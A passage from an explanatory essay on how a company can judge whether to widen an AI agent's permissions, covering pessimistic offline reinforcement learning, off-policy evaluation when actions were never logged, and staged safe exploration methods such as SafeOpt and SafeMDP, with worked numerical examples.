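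Rewards in their setting run from 0 to 1, and the method raises any negative result to 0. An action without records therefore ends up at exactly 0, the lowest possible value. It can tie with a documented action whose penalty has brought it down to 0, but it can't beat any documented action. Whether an untried action looks good or bad then no longer depends on the scale of the rewards, provided that 0 really is the worst outcome. A company that grades by deductions, so that its rewards are negative, would have to shift its scale first.

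For a task of H steps, Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$V^{*} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \;\le\; 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[\,\Gamma(s_h, a_h)\,\big]$$

The left side is the shortfall of the pessimistic policy relative to the best possible one. The right side is twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. Actions off that path add nothing to the sum, however little data the log contains on them. If the best policy for the office agent only reads and drafts, having no data on sending does not increase the right side.

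If the best policy sends, that step adds 2β to the bound. Increasing the log from 400 drafts to 40,000 reduces what each drafting step adds from 0.1β to 0.01β, but the sending step still adds 2β. The penalty has to cover the largest possible error, so β must be at least as large as the most reward the agent could still get. A bound that includes 2β is therefore too large to guarantee anything.

Jin and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the shortfall. For any learning method, there is some environment and log in which the shortfall is at least a fixed fraction of the same sum, without the factor β. No method can therefore make up for missing data in every case, but an agent that happened to have accurate outside knowledge about sending could do better than this worst case.

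The zero count is decisive only if the method treats each action as unrelated to the others. When Jin and colleagues describe actions by features instead of listing them in a table, the penalty depends on how well the log covers those features. If the company described sending only by its text and recipient, both of which are common in the log, the penalty would be small and even a nominally pessimistic agent might send the message.

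Recent theory has made the penalty for rare actions less excessive. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) favours a version that also accounts for how much an action's results vary, and calls the version based on counts alone overly pessimistic. An action with 12 nearly identical results then gets a smaller penalty than one with 12 scattered results. The refinement doesn't help a blocked action, which has no results to compare.

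### Counting records before changing the policy

SPIBB, a method from Laroche and colleagues, sets a minimum number of records for each action in each situation. If the log contains fewer, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the old policy, π_b. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among the actions that meet the minimum.

Suppose the office agent has handled 412 complaints. It drafted an ordinary reply to 400 of them and a refund offer to 12, and the restriction blocked it from sending anything. Its grades are 4 for an ordinary reply and 5 for a refund offer. The network estimates 9 for sending, but has no data to support that estimate.

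| Action | Records | Estimate | Old policy | New policy, threshold 10 | New policy, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an ordinary reply | 400 | 4 | 97% | 0% | 97% |
| Draft a refund offer | 12 | 5 | 3% | 100% | 3% |
| Send a message | 0 | 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of 10, the agent switches entirely to refund offers based on 12 grades, and with a threshold of 20 it changes nothing. It does not send in either case, although sending has the highest estimate. With a longer log, refund offers would pass both thresholds, but sending would still have no records, so it would fail any threshold of 1 or more.

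Laroche and colleagues mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) found 10 to be the best compromise. Only experiments support thresholds this small, because Laroche and colleagues' theoretical guarantee requires far larger ones. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, a discount factor of 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1, their formula requires about 8 million records of each move in each square. That many records would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the new policy is at most 0.1 worse than the old one.

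In experiments on such a grid, the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers generated logs and trained new policies 100,000 times. Ordinary learning raised the average score but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from very large logs, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two examples of them. SPIBB's worst 1% of runs matched or beat the old policy, except for slight failures when the threshold was low and the log held only ten attempts.

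SPIBB's theory requires the developer to supply the old policy that collected the log. For the office agent, this is the policy with its mask on, which gives sending a probability of 0. Without the mask, the same network might give a blocked action a probability of 4.6%, as in the four-action example, and SPIBB would then copy the 4.6%. A programmer who reads probabilities straight from the network could overlook this requirement.

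### Survival instinct

Pessimism can keep an agent close to its data even when its rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents on standard data sets. For many agents, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On Hopper data, agents with these false rewards often hopped better than the policy that collected the data, and they stayed upright for longer, although none of the false rewards favoured staying upright.

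Part of the explanation is that each recording stopped when the robot fell, so there are no data on what happens after a fall. A pessimistic agent plans ahead to avoid falling for that reason. The longer recordings also tended to be the better ones. An agent whose only objective was to stay within its data would therefore learn to hop.

This did not work everywhere. Every recording in the data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had the same length, and agents trained on false rewards mostly did no better there than the logging policy. More varied data also made agents more dependent on correct rewards, because they could stay within the data in more ways, some of them bad.

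More importantly for a widening, Li and colleagues prove that if the log contains only safe situations, and some safe policy stays within it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably visit only safe situations. They tested this by deleting every unsafe step from a safety benchmark and training ordinary pessimistic agents on the rest. The agents did about as well as the best specialised methods, except in one group of tasks where other methods struggled too. A restriction similarly filters the log as it accumulates. Nothing leaves the office in the office agent's log, so a pessimistic agent would tend to keep it that way after the widening, even if the grades were flawed.

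The same tendency preserves bad habits. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favour behaviour the user doesn't want, correct rewards may not be enough to produce the right behaviour. They suggest training a copy of the agent on false rewards as a check. If a copy of the office agent trained with every grade set to zero drafted as well as the original, the company would know that the grades had contributed little to the agent's good record.

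### Restriction alone does not produce pessimism

Training under a restriction does not make an ordinary agent pessimistic. The restriction keeps blocked actions out of the log, but ordinary learning methods do not penalize actions for being absent from it.

Kumar and colleagues compared conservative Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a standard method that does not penalise actions missing from the data, on 18 data sets from simulated robots. On their scale, random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Conservative Q-learning scored higher on 17 of the 18 data sets. On expert Hopper data, it scored 109.9 and soft actor-critic 0.7. Its lead was small on data from random behaviour, such as 35.4 to 30.5 for HalfCheetah, probably because random behaviour includes a wider range of actions.

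Laroche and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated helicopter task. A standard deep Q-learning agent, trained on a log from a reasonably good policy, did worse than that policy on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. Agents trained on the same logs with a threshold of 8 or more beat that policy on average and in their worst runs.

Adding pessimism is easy. Conservative Q-learning adds fewer than 20 lines of code to standard programs, and all these methods run on an existing log. The company could therefore retrain its office agent on the six months of drafts before granting the new permission.

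### The cost of an unused permission

The company would then have granted a permission that its agent does not use. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data even if their true value might be high. If sending is worth 8 and drafting 6, the office agent gives up 2 points on every message. The company also would not learn whether the restriction was needed, because the log would look the same whether sending was harmless or disastrous.

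Too much pessimism can also make an agent worse at the work it is permitted to do. In Laroche and colleagues' grid, an agent trained to plan for the worst case learned to stay in the middle, where the log had the most records, and ignored the goal. Another method, which penalises rare actions, produced much the same result with its penalty set to 0.004, worked very well at 0.003, and behaved like ordinary learning at 0.002. A company without a simulator would have trouble finding such a narrow range.

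Defenders of this view reply that the missing data cause the loss, and that pessimism is the right default until someone collects new data. Jin and colleagues' lower limit applies to every method that has only the log. An agent that sends messages anyway is taking a gamble, not making better use of the log. The people who receive the messages bear part of the risk, and the company should decide whether to take it.

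Once the company decides to collect data, it can use the penalty to choose where to start. Exploring agents often add a bonus to their estimates for poorly documented actions so that they will try them. Jin and colleagues' penalty is that bonus with the sign reversed, so the penalty that keeps the office agent from sending also identifies sending as the action it has the most left to learn about. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns from repeated rounds of data may do better if it keeps trying its rare actions. A developer can also fine-tune a pessimistic agent with live experience.

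The strength of the reply depends on how much risk and effort a trial involves. It is strong when one mistake could ruin a customer relationship. But if the company could test the agent in an afternoon by having it send twenty messages to staff, a lack of data is a poor reason to restrict it to drafts for another year.

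## The view that untried actions can be judged from existing records

An agent given permission to delete files or move money could do lasting harm the first time it uses that permission. Supporters of this view would therefore rather estimate in advance how an agent with wider permissions would perform, using the log and the assumptions the company is willing to make about the new actions. If the estimate looks bad, the company can withhold the permissions before any harm occurs.

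The log already covers most of what the agent would do with wider permissions. An office agent newly allowed to send messages would still spend much of its time reading and drafting, and the company has six months of grades for that work, so only the rest of what the agent would do is in doubt.

### Weights, predictions and corrections

The simplest case is a task of one step, in which the agent sees a complaint, takes one action and gets a grade from 0 to 1. Suppose the office agent drafts an ordinary reply to a random 80% of complaints and a refund offer to the other 20%. Ordinary replies average 0.65 and refund offers 0.9, so the overall average is 0.7. The company wants to know what the average would be if the agent drafted equal numbers of each.

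Importance weighting, the reweighting method that misjudged policies in Sachdeva and colleagues' example, counts some log entries more heavily than others:

$$\hat V_{\text{weighting}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

Here n is the number of entries, π is the new policy and π₀ is the logging policy. Each ordinary reply gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each refund offer gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.9 = 0.775, which is what an even split would earn. This works because an action makes up a share π₀ of the log, and multiplying by π/π₀ turns that share into π. The method needs the probability with which the logging policy chose each action, and that probability must not be zero. It also needs plenty of data on rare actions. If the agent had offered refunds for only 1% of complaints, each offer would get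 a weight of 50, and a few grades that were high by chance could determine the result.

The direct method fits a model q̂(s, a) to the log, which predicts the average grade for each action in each situation. It then averages the predictions over the actions that the new policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a)$$

The direct method needs no logged probabilities and its results vary less, but its accuracy depends entirely on the model. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for ordinary replies and 1.0 for refund offers. The method then gives 0.8 for an even split between the two, which is too high, and a longer log does not help if the model has the wrong form.

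The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and adds a weighted average of the model's errors on the logged entries:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{direct}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

Ordinary replies earn 0.05 more than the model predicts, and refund offers earn 0.1 less. The correction is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.1 = −0.025, which lowers the model's estimate from 0.8 to the correct 0.775. With full support, the estimator is right on average if either the logged probabilities or the model is right, which is why it is called doubly robust. Kato and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy*, note that under certain conditions it also has the lowest large-sample error possible for this family of estimators.

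### What the log leaves open

The company now considers a policy that sends a message in a random 20% of cases and otherwise acts as before. Every logged entry gets a weight of 0.8, so importance weighting estimates the policy's value as 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The log has no entries for sending, so this estimate treats sending as worth 0.

A common variant, normalised weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of entries. It gives 0.56/0.8 = 0.7, which is correct only if sent messages earn the same average as the drafts.

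The other two methods use the model's estimate of the value of sending. If that estimate is 0.8, the direct method gives 0.704 and the doubly robust estimator gives 0.72. The doubly robust estimator removes the model's errors on drafts, but Sachdeva and colleagues show that it uses the model's estimate unchanged for an unsupported action, because the log has no results to correct it with. The estimator is therefore no more robust than the direct method for sending.

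| Method | Estimate | What it assumes about sent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.56 | They earn 0 |
| Normalised weighting | 0.70 | They earn the same average as drafts, 0.7 |
| Direct method | 0.704 | The model's 0.8 is right (as are its other predictions) |
| Doubly robust | 0.72 | The model's 0.8 is right |
| Range of possible values | 0.56 to 0.76 | They earn between 0 and 1 |

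The true value is 0.56 plus 0.2 times the average grade of sent messages, so it could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.76. More data from the restricted agent cannot narrow that range. Two offices could be identical except that every sent message would earn 0 in one and 1 in the other. Under the restriction, both would produce the same kind of log, so any method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both. The best compromise, 0.66, is off by 0.1 in each. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) proves a lower limit on the error of any estimator in one-step problems of this type with rewards in a fixed range.

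Reporting the whole range that fits the data is known as partial identification. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, give the general form, which goes back to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1990:

$$V_{\text{known}} + m\, r_{\min} \;\le\; V(\pi) \;\le\; V_{\text{known}} + m\, r_{\max}$$

V_known is the part of the value that the log supports, m is the share of the new policy's choices that fall on unsupported actions, and the other two symbols are the lowest and highest possible rewards. The company can find m without risk by running the new policy on logged situations, without sending anything, and counting how often it chooses to send.

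Sachdeva and colleagues offer another way to estimate m, which works even if nobody knows which actions the logging policy ruled out. They prove that the average weight and m add up to 1, so an average weight of 0.8 suggests that m is 0.2. This method needs a lot of data when the logging policy rarely takes some actions. By their formula, if the rarest supported action has a probability of 0.2, about 18,000 entries are enough to estimate m to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If that probability is 0.01, it takes about 7.4 million entries.

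Even a wide range can help with the decision. The agent currently averages 0.7, and wider permissions could raise that by at most 0.06 or lower it by at most 0.14. They would improve the average only if sent messages average more than 0.7, and a manager may well have an informed opinion about whether they would. If the agent sent messages in only 5% of cases, the range would shrink to between 0.665 and 0.715.

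But all of this assumes that the grades cover the worst possible outcome. A message that drives away a major customer could be far worse than a useless draft. If the worst outcome is −10 on the same scale, the lower end of the range falls from 0.56 to −1.44. The assumption that the worst case is known is weakest for the actions that developers have most reason to block.

### Confidence in the wrong number

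A cautious company might want a figure that the new policy is almost certain to reach. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls this high-confidence off-policy evaluation and defines the goal as a lower limit on the policy's value that is correct with a chosen probability. Thomas and colleagues developed the best-known method in 2015. As *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes it, the method puts a confidence interval around the importance-weighted estimate and judges the policy by the lower end. One version of that lower end is

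$$\bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\sigma^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,b \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where X̄ is the average of the weighted rewards, σ̂² is their variance, b is the width of the range they can take and 1 − δ is the confidence level.

Suppose every grade is either 0 or 1 and the log has a million entries. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a lower limit of 0.559 and an upper limit of 0.561 for the policy that sends 20% of the time, but the true value could be 0.76. The interval is so narrow because it covers only the chance error from the logged grades, which is very small with a million entries.

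The lower limit is still valid here, but only because no grade can be below 0. If the company subtracts 1 from every grade, so that they run from −1 to 0, the lower limit becomes −0.241. The true value could be as low as −0.44, so the 95% guarantee would be false. The proof requires the weighted rewards to average out to the policy's true value, which happens only with full support or if the missing actions earn 0.

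### Guessing the missing rewards or limiting their share

The company has to add an assumption to narrow the range. Sachdeva and colleagues compared several remedies for agents that learn from logs with gaps. They used a set of small photographs, which the agent had to label, and a set of credit-card transactions. They created the gaps by setting any probability below 1% in the logging policy to zero, and varied how many actions this removed.

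Forbidding the missing actions worked poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best one. Assigning them the lowest possible reward tended to work better, and using a model's predictions usually worked better still. The doubly robust estimator and a limit on how often the new policy may take unsupported actions both did well on both data sets. With the best setting of that limit, the agent labelled 88.4% of the photographs correctly when the logging policy never took 43% of the actions, and 85.2% when it never took 81% of them.

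The researchers then hid some of the input features from the reward model. Every method that relied on the model's predictions got much worse, but the limit on unsupported actions was unaffected because it uses no model, so they recommend it. The company can't use the limit to judge whether sending is a good idea, but it keeps m small, which caps the harm a wrong guess can do.

These results probably overstate how well the remedies would work for a blocked action. A policy that never labels one photograph "cat" will still use that label for others, so the reward model had real results for each label to extrapolate from. It would have no such results for a blocked action like sending.

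### Similar situations

Khan and colleagues replace trust in a model with a weaker assumption, that an action's average reward changes only gradually from one situation to the next. If the log contains the action in situation s′ but not in s, then

$$\mu(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\le\; \mu(s) \;\le\; \mu(s') + L\,d(s,s')$$

where μ is the action's average reward, d is the distance between the two situations and L limits how quickly the reward can change. The calculation uses whichever logged situation gives the tightest limit.

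Suppose the company had let the agent send messages to colleagues but not to customers. Messages to colleagues average 0.9, and a regular customer is 0.2 away from the nearest colleague on the company's scale. With L at 1, messages to regular customers must average at least 0.7. If the new policy's 20% consists of such messages, the range narrows from 0.56–0.76 to 0.70–0.76, and widening the permissions looks safe. With L at 3, the minimum average falls to 0.3 and the range is 0.62–0.76. With L at 4.5 or above, the assumption no longer raises the lower end of the range.

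The choice of L therefore matters, and the log can only rule out values that are too small. In a test on a biological data set, an L of 1 conflicted with the fitted rewards in about a fifth of trials with 1,000 records and in all trials with 3,000. But a value that fits the log may still be too small, because the reward may change faster outside the region that the log covers. For example, colleagues put up with a clumsy message but customers may leave, and more records of messages to colleagues would not reveal this difference. Khan et al. advise against committing to one value and suggest instead working out how smooth the rewards would have to be for the new policy to meet the company's standard, then judging whether that is plausible.

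They also tested the method on a case very close to a widening of permissions. They had records from one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, showing which featured articles the site had picked at random and whether users clicked. They kept only the records that fitted a restricted policy, which withheld the less promising half of the articles from users who scored 0.5 or less on one feature. Then they estimated what would happen if the cut-off were lowered so that more users could see every article. There was a gap for 4.3% of the records at a cut-off of 0.4 and for 16.8% at 0.25.

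The direct method overestimated the clicks. With L at 1, the smoothness ranges were 91.5% narrower than the assumption-free ranges for the smaller change and 73.5% narrower for the larger one. Because the original data were random, the researchers could estimate the true click rates. For the larger values of L, the smoothness ranges consistently overlapped the 95% confidence intervals of those estimates.

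If an action is blocked in every situation, there is no s′ to start from, and the range stays as wide as before. The company would instead have to assume something about how rewards change from one action to another. Khan and colleagues mention research that makes such assumptions, including work on drug doses that assumes both benefits and harmful effects increase with the dose. A similar assumption might suit a higher refund limit, since refunds of up to $50 offer some guide to a refund of $60, but drafting and sending are not points on a scale like that.

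### Similar actions

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, describe actions by their features and weight the features instead of the actions. Their example happens to involve an action that the logging policy never takes and the new policy takes 20% of the time. Suppose the actions are films to recommend and the feature is the genre a viewer sees in them:

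| Genre | Share in the log | Share under the new policy | Weight | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

With these rewards (which are not part of their example), the new policy's expected reward is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.71. Weighting by genre gives exactly 0.71 even though one of the films is missing from the log, while weighting by film gives 0.58.

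The method assumes that the log contains every feature the new policy would produce, and that these features capture everything about an action that affects the reward. Saito and Joachims acknowledge that the second assumption is hard to verify from a log. If it fails, the error depends on how much rewards differ between actions with the same features, and on how far the new policy departs from the old one.

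Sending a message breaks one assumption or the other. No logged action has effects outside the office, so if the descriptions of actions include that feature, the records contain nothing comparable to sending. If the descriptions omit it, a sent message looks the same as a draft.

Features are often hard to choose by hand, so *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) derives them from the internal outputs of a reward model. This gave better estimates than hand-picked features on synthetic and real data. But the reward model has no results to learn from for a blocked action, so useful information about it would still have to come from outside the log.

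### Accuracy in tests

Saito and Joachims also tested the estimators' accuracy in simulations with 10,000 records. When they increased the number of actions from 10 to 5,000, the average squared error of importance weighting grew more than 300-fold. Weighting by features had an error 1.4 times smaller than importance weighting with 10 actions and 12.4 times smaller with 5,000.

They then removed up to 900 of 1,000 actions from the log. When the researchers supplied the correct feature weights, the error of Saito and Joachims' method hardly changed. When the method had to estimate the weights from the log, it still mostly beat the alternatives but fell further behind the version with correct weights as more actions were removed. The total error of importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator went down, because their estimates varied less from one sample to the next and this outweighed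 the growing bias. A developer who looks only at an estimate's stability could conclude that a log with more gaps is better.

Leaving out some features sometimes reduced the error too. It was lowest with 4 of the 20 missing, because the estimates varied less, even though leaving them out broke the assumption that the features capture everything.

The researchers also tested the methods on 100,000 real recommendations from an online fashion store with 240 items. Feature weighting with automatic feature selection beat importance weighting in about 80% of runs, while the other methods, including feature weighting without automatic selection, performed about the same as importance weighting. But the store had picked the logged items at random, so every item had full support. The result is good evidence that features make estimates more precise, but the experiment did not test how well features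 can make up for missing data on a blocked action.

### Other times and other rules

A company may have allowed an action in the past, or in some cases but not others. Kato and Kaneko combine batches of records that a company collected under different policies, and an action may have zero probability in some of the batches. If the office agent could send messages for two weeks in January before someone blocked messaging, those two weeks are the most useful part of the log. The method assumes that only the policy changed between batches. The mix of situations and the results of each action must have stayed the same, so January's complaints would have to resemble June's.

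*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* uses fixed rules. Suppose the agent sends replies to customers who spend under $1,000 a year and drafts them for everyone else. Customers just below and just above the $1,000 line are nearly alike, so comparing their results shows what sending adds there. If sending adds 0.1, the method assumes it adds the same for every customer, including those who spend $50,000. Without this assumption, the comparison is valid only near the line, though that is enough to judge a small move of the line.

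The method has been applied to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers got a coupon. The resulting estimate was that offering the coupon to more customers would raise revenue by more than it cost. Although this change resembles giving an agent wider permissions, it didn't involve an untried action, because Mercari had already given the coupon to many customers. The method requires the old policy to have chosen every action in at least some cases.

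### Tasks with many steps

Office work often takes several steps, and the range of possible values widens with each one. Suppose a task has ten steps, the new policy takes a previously blocked action 20% of the time at each step, and the company grades the whole task from 0 to 1. Only about 11% of the new policy's runs (0.8¹⁰) would contain no previously blocked actions. If those runs average 0.7, the policy's true value could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.97.

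Good features don't necessarily solve this. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that the number of records needed can grow as (d/2)^H for tasks of H steps, even when the true value of every policy is an exact weighted sum of d known features and the log covers all the features as evenly as possible. Under the same assumptions, a modest amount of data is enough for accurate estimates in one-step tasks. With eight features, the bound is on the order of a million records for ten steps and a trillion for twenty.

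The proof constructs a task in which small errors multiply. With eight features, the log covers four of the five situations at each step. The fifth situation's features are half the sum of the other four's, so its estimated value is half the sum of theirs. If all four estimates are 0.001 too high, the fifth is 0.002 too high. The agent can reach the fifth situation from the previous step, so the error carries over to that step's four estimates and doubles again. After ten steps, an error of 0.001 has grown to about 1.

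This is a worst case, and most real tasks are probably not this bad. Wang and colleagues identify two conditions that prevent the explosion. One is that the new policy leads to situations much like those in the log. The other is that the features can represent every intermediate result of the calculation, as well as the true values. Widening an agent's permissions puts the first condition at risk, because an agent that sends messages will receive replies that the old agent never saw.

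Learning a good policy from a fixed log can be just as hard. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider a developer who must choose the logging policy in advance, knowing nothing about the environment. For A actions, S situations and a tolerated shortfall of ε, the number of recorded task runs must be at least proportional to

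$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

A combination lock illustrates the reason. If a reward comes only after ten correct choices in a row and each choice has four options, a random policy opens the lock about once in a million attempts. An agent that could adjust its attempts as it went would need far fewer.

Xiao and colleagues show that a logging policy can do no better here than choosing all actions equally often. If the policy takes one action only 1% of the time at each step, the factor of 4 per step becomes 100. If an action is blocked, its probability is zero and no number of records is enough. In the worst case, a log from an already good policy doesn't help either, because halving the remaining shortfall can take just as many records. The problem is manageable if the task is short or has few situations. They also warn that the encouraging results on offline reinforcement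 learning benchmarks almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider unrealistic.

### Simulators and learned models

A simulator can remove the need for such enormous logs. If a developer can try any action in any situation, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the number of situations and actions and with the cube of the effective task length, according to results that Xiao and colleagues discuss. The office agent could then send thousands of simulated messages in an afternoon, but the company has to assume that simulated customers react as real ones do. If the simulator's designers do not expect a certain kind of message to draw an angry reply, the agent will not receive one until it writes to real people.

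The company could instead learn a model of the environment from its log. *Bootstrapping with Models* proposes two methods that do this to set approximate limits on a policy's value. Bootstrapping means drawing many random samples from the log and fitting a model to each. The spread of the models' predictions is a reasonable guide to their uncertainty for actions in the log. But all the models would lack the same information about sending, so their predictions might agree closely because they extrapolate in the same way. The narrow spread would then make the company overconfident.

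A few live results would be more useful here than many more drafts. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, argue that a log alone generally cannot remove the error from actions it does not cover. Their algorithms use the log for well-documented actions and try only the others live. Under their assumptions, the loss from those attempts grows with the square root of the number of undocumented actions. The office agent already has plenty of records of its drafts, so it would use every live attempt to learn about sending.

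## The view that new permissions should be tried in stages

The two offices' logs of drafts are identical, but a single sent message can distinguish the offices. Real grades vary more than in that example, and the company would need more than one message, but each message sent would add evidence that drafts can't supply.

Supporters of this view accept that some trials will go badly and try to limit the damage. They would widen an agent's permissions in stages and test it between stages. The office agent might first send messages to staff, then to a few regular customers, then to everyone. Some methods keep the agent close to actions that have already worked, while others limit the harm its trials can do.

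The log can still help decide which trials are worth running. One of the algorithms by Tran-The and colleagues skips a trial when the logged action earned more than the algorithm's estimate for any alternative. A trial might be worth running for a complaint whose draft scored 0.2, but would not be for one whose draft got full marks.

### Moving outwards from settings that worked

Suppose the company lets the office agent grant refunds, and so far it has granted only 30% of the purchase price. Each refund gets a score for how well it turned out, and the company never wants to use a refund size whose average score is below 0.5. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed an algorithm called SafeOpt for problems of this kind. It allows an untried setting x′ if some tried setting x satisfies

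$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where ℓ(x) is the lower end of the confidence interval for the average score at x and h is the safety threshold. As in Khan and colleagues' method, d is a distance and L limits how quickly the score can change.

If the lower bound at a setting of 0.3 is 0.9 and the score changes by at most 2 per unit, the score at 0.5 must be at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. That just meets the threshold, so the agent may grant refunds of up to 50%. If trials at 50% then give a lower bound of 0.7, the limit rises to 60%, because 0.7 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If they give a lower bound of only 0.5, the limit stays at 50%.

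In each round, SafeOpt goes through four steps:

1. It calculates a confidence interval for every setting with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings have similar results.
2. It adds every setting that satisfies the inequality to the safe set.
3. Within the safe set, it finds the settings that might be the best and those where a good result would make new settings safe.
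4. It tries whichever of these has the widest confidence interval.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the developer chooses, every setting the algorithm tries has a true average at or above the threshold. After a finite number of trials, it also finds a setting close to the best one it can reach safely. However, it can't cross a range of unsafe settings to reach safe ones on the other side. If refunds of 60% to 70% annoy customers but full refunds delight them, the algorithm will never discover full refunds. The guarantee covers only averages, so a single refund at a "safe" setting can still turn out badly.

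The researchers tested SafeOpt on film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For one viewer, it started from *Return of the Jedi*, and its first four recommendations all scored above the threshold. A standard algorithm's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. Across all the film tests, SafeOpt very rarely recommended a film below the threshold.

The guarantee depends on L, which the developer has to supply. If the company assumes 2 but the true value is 4, the score at 50% could be as low as 0.1. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that some popular variants calculate the safe set without L. They use the statistical model's confidence intervals instead, which are only as reliable as the model.

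SafeOpt can also waste trials. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) objects that the method expands the safe set in every direction, even towards settings already known to be worse than others. The company might keep testing ever larger refunds after it was clear that small ones worked better.

### Keeping a way back

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, but many actions change what the agent can do next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the method to such cases with an algorithm called SafeMDP. Before the agent may enter a new situation, the algorithm must establish that the situation is safe and that the agent can get there and back safely.

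In one test, a simulated Mars rover used SafeMDP to explore a height map of a real area measuring 120 by 70 metres. The area had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds and kept out of the crater. Without the requirement for a way back, it soon got stuck. With that requirement but no safety threshold, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe action.

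The theory guarantees, with high probability, that the agent explores everything it can safely reach and never enters an unsafe situation. But it assumes that each action always has the same result and that the agent knows this result in advance, and customers are not that predictable. The rover test also used less cautious settings than the theorem requires, meant to keep the rover safe at each step rather than over the whole run. The difference can be large. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being safe, a run of 525 steps would be entirely safe only about 0.5% of the time.

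*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) had already defined safety as the ability to return. It showed that restricting an agent to policies that guarantee this ability is NP-hard, so an exact solution is probably impractical for large problems. Its algorithm considers only some of the safe policies, so it may miss the best one.

The requirement that actions be reversible helps a company design the stages. Moving a file to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days meets the requirement, but deleting it permanently does not. Sending a message doesn't meet it either, but the company could hold each outgoing message for ten minutes so that an employee can cancel it. The agent could then practise most of the new action while mistakes could still be undone.

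### Permissions without a tried neighbour

The agent has tried a refund close to 40%, but it has tried nothing that close to "delete". The nearest tried action might be archiving, with a lower bound of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the inequality would allow deletion only if L times the distance between the two actions were at most 0.4. The company couldn't determine from its log whether that distance should be 0.1 or 10.

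Sui and colleagues assume that the developer starts with at least one setting known to be safe. The developer can therefore use their method to extend a permission, but not to justify using one for the first time. If the company declared deletion safe to get started, it would be assuming what it wanted to test.

Splitting the permission into smaller parts helps with every step after the first, because each would be similar to one already tried. The company could let the agent delete one old newsletter, then newsletters from the past year, then larger batches. The first deletion would need some other justification, such as a full backup. Moving from newsletters to contracts would be another large change, however many newsletters the agent had deleted without trouble.

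*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) proves that a method of this kind can finish exploring in finite time in systems with more complicated dynamics, but the version of the method with the larger safe set still assumes a known limit on how quickly safety can change.

### Paying for trials from a margin

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, limit the cost of trials instead of their distance from familiar actions, so an untried action needs no neighbour. They describe a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their rule is

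$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad \text{for every } t$$

where μ₀ is the average reward of the usual action, μ_{a_s} is the average reward of the action the agent takes at step s, and α is the share of reward the company is willing to lose.

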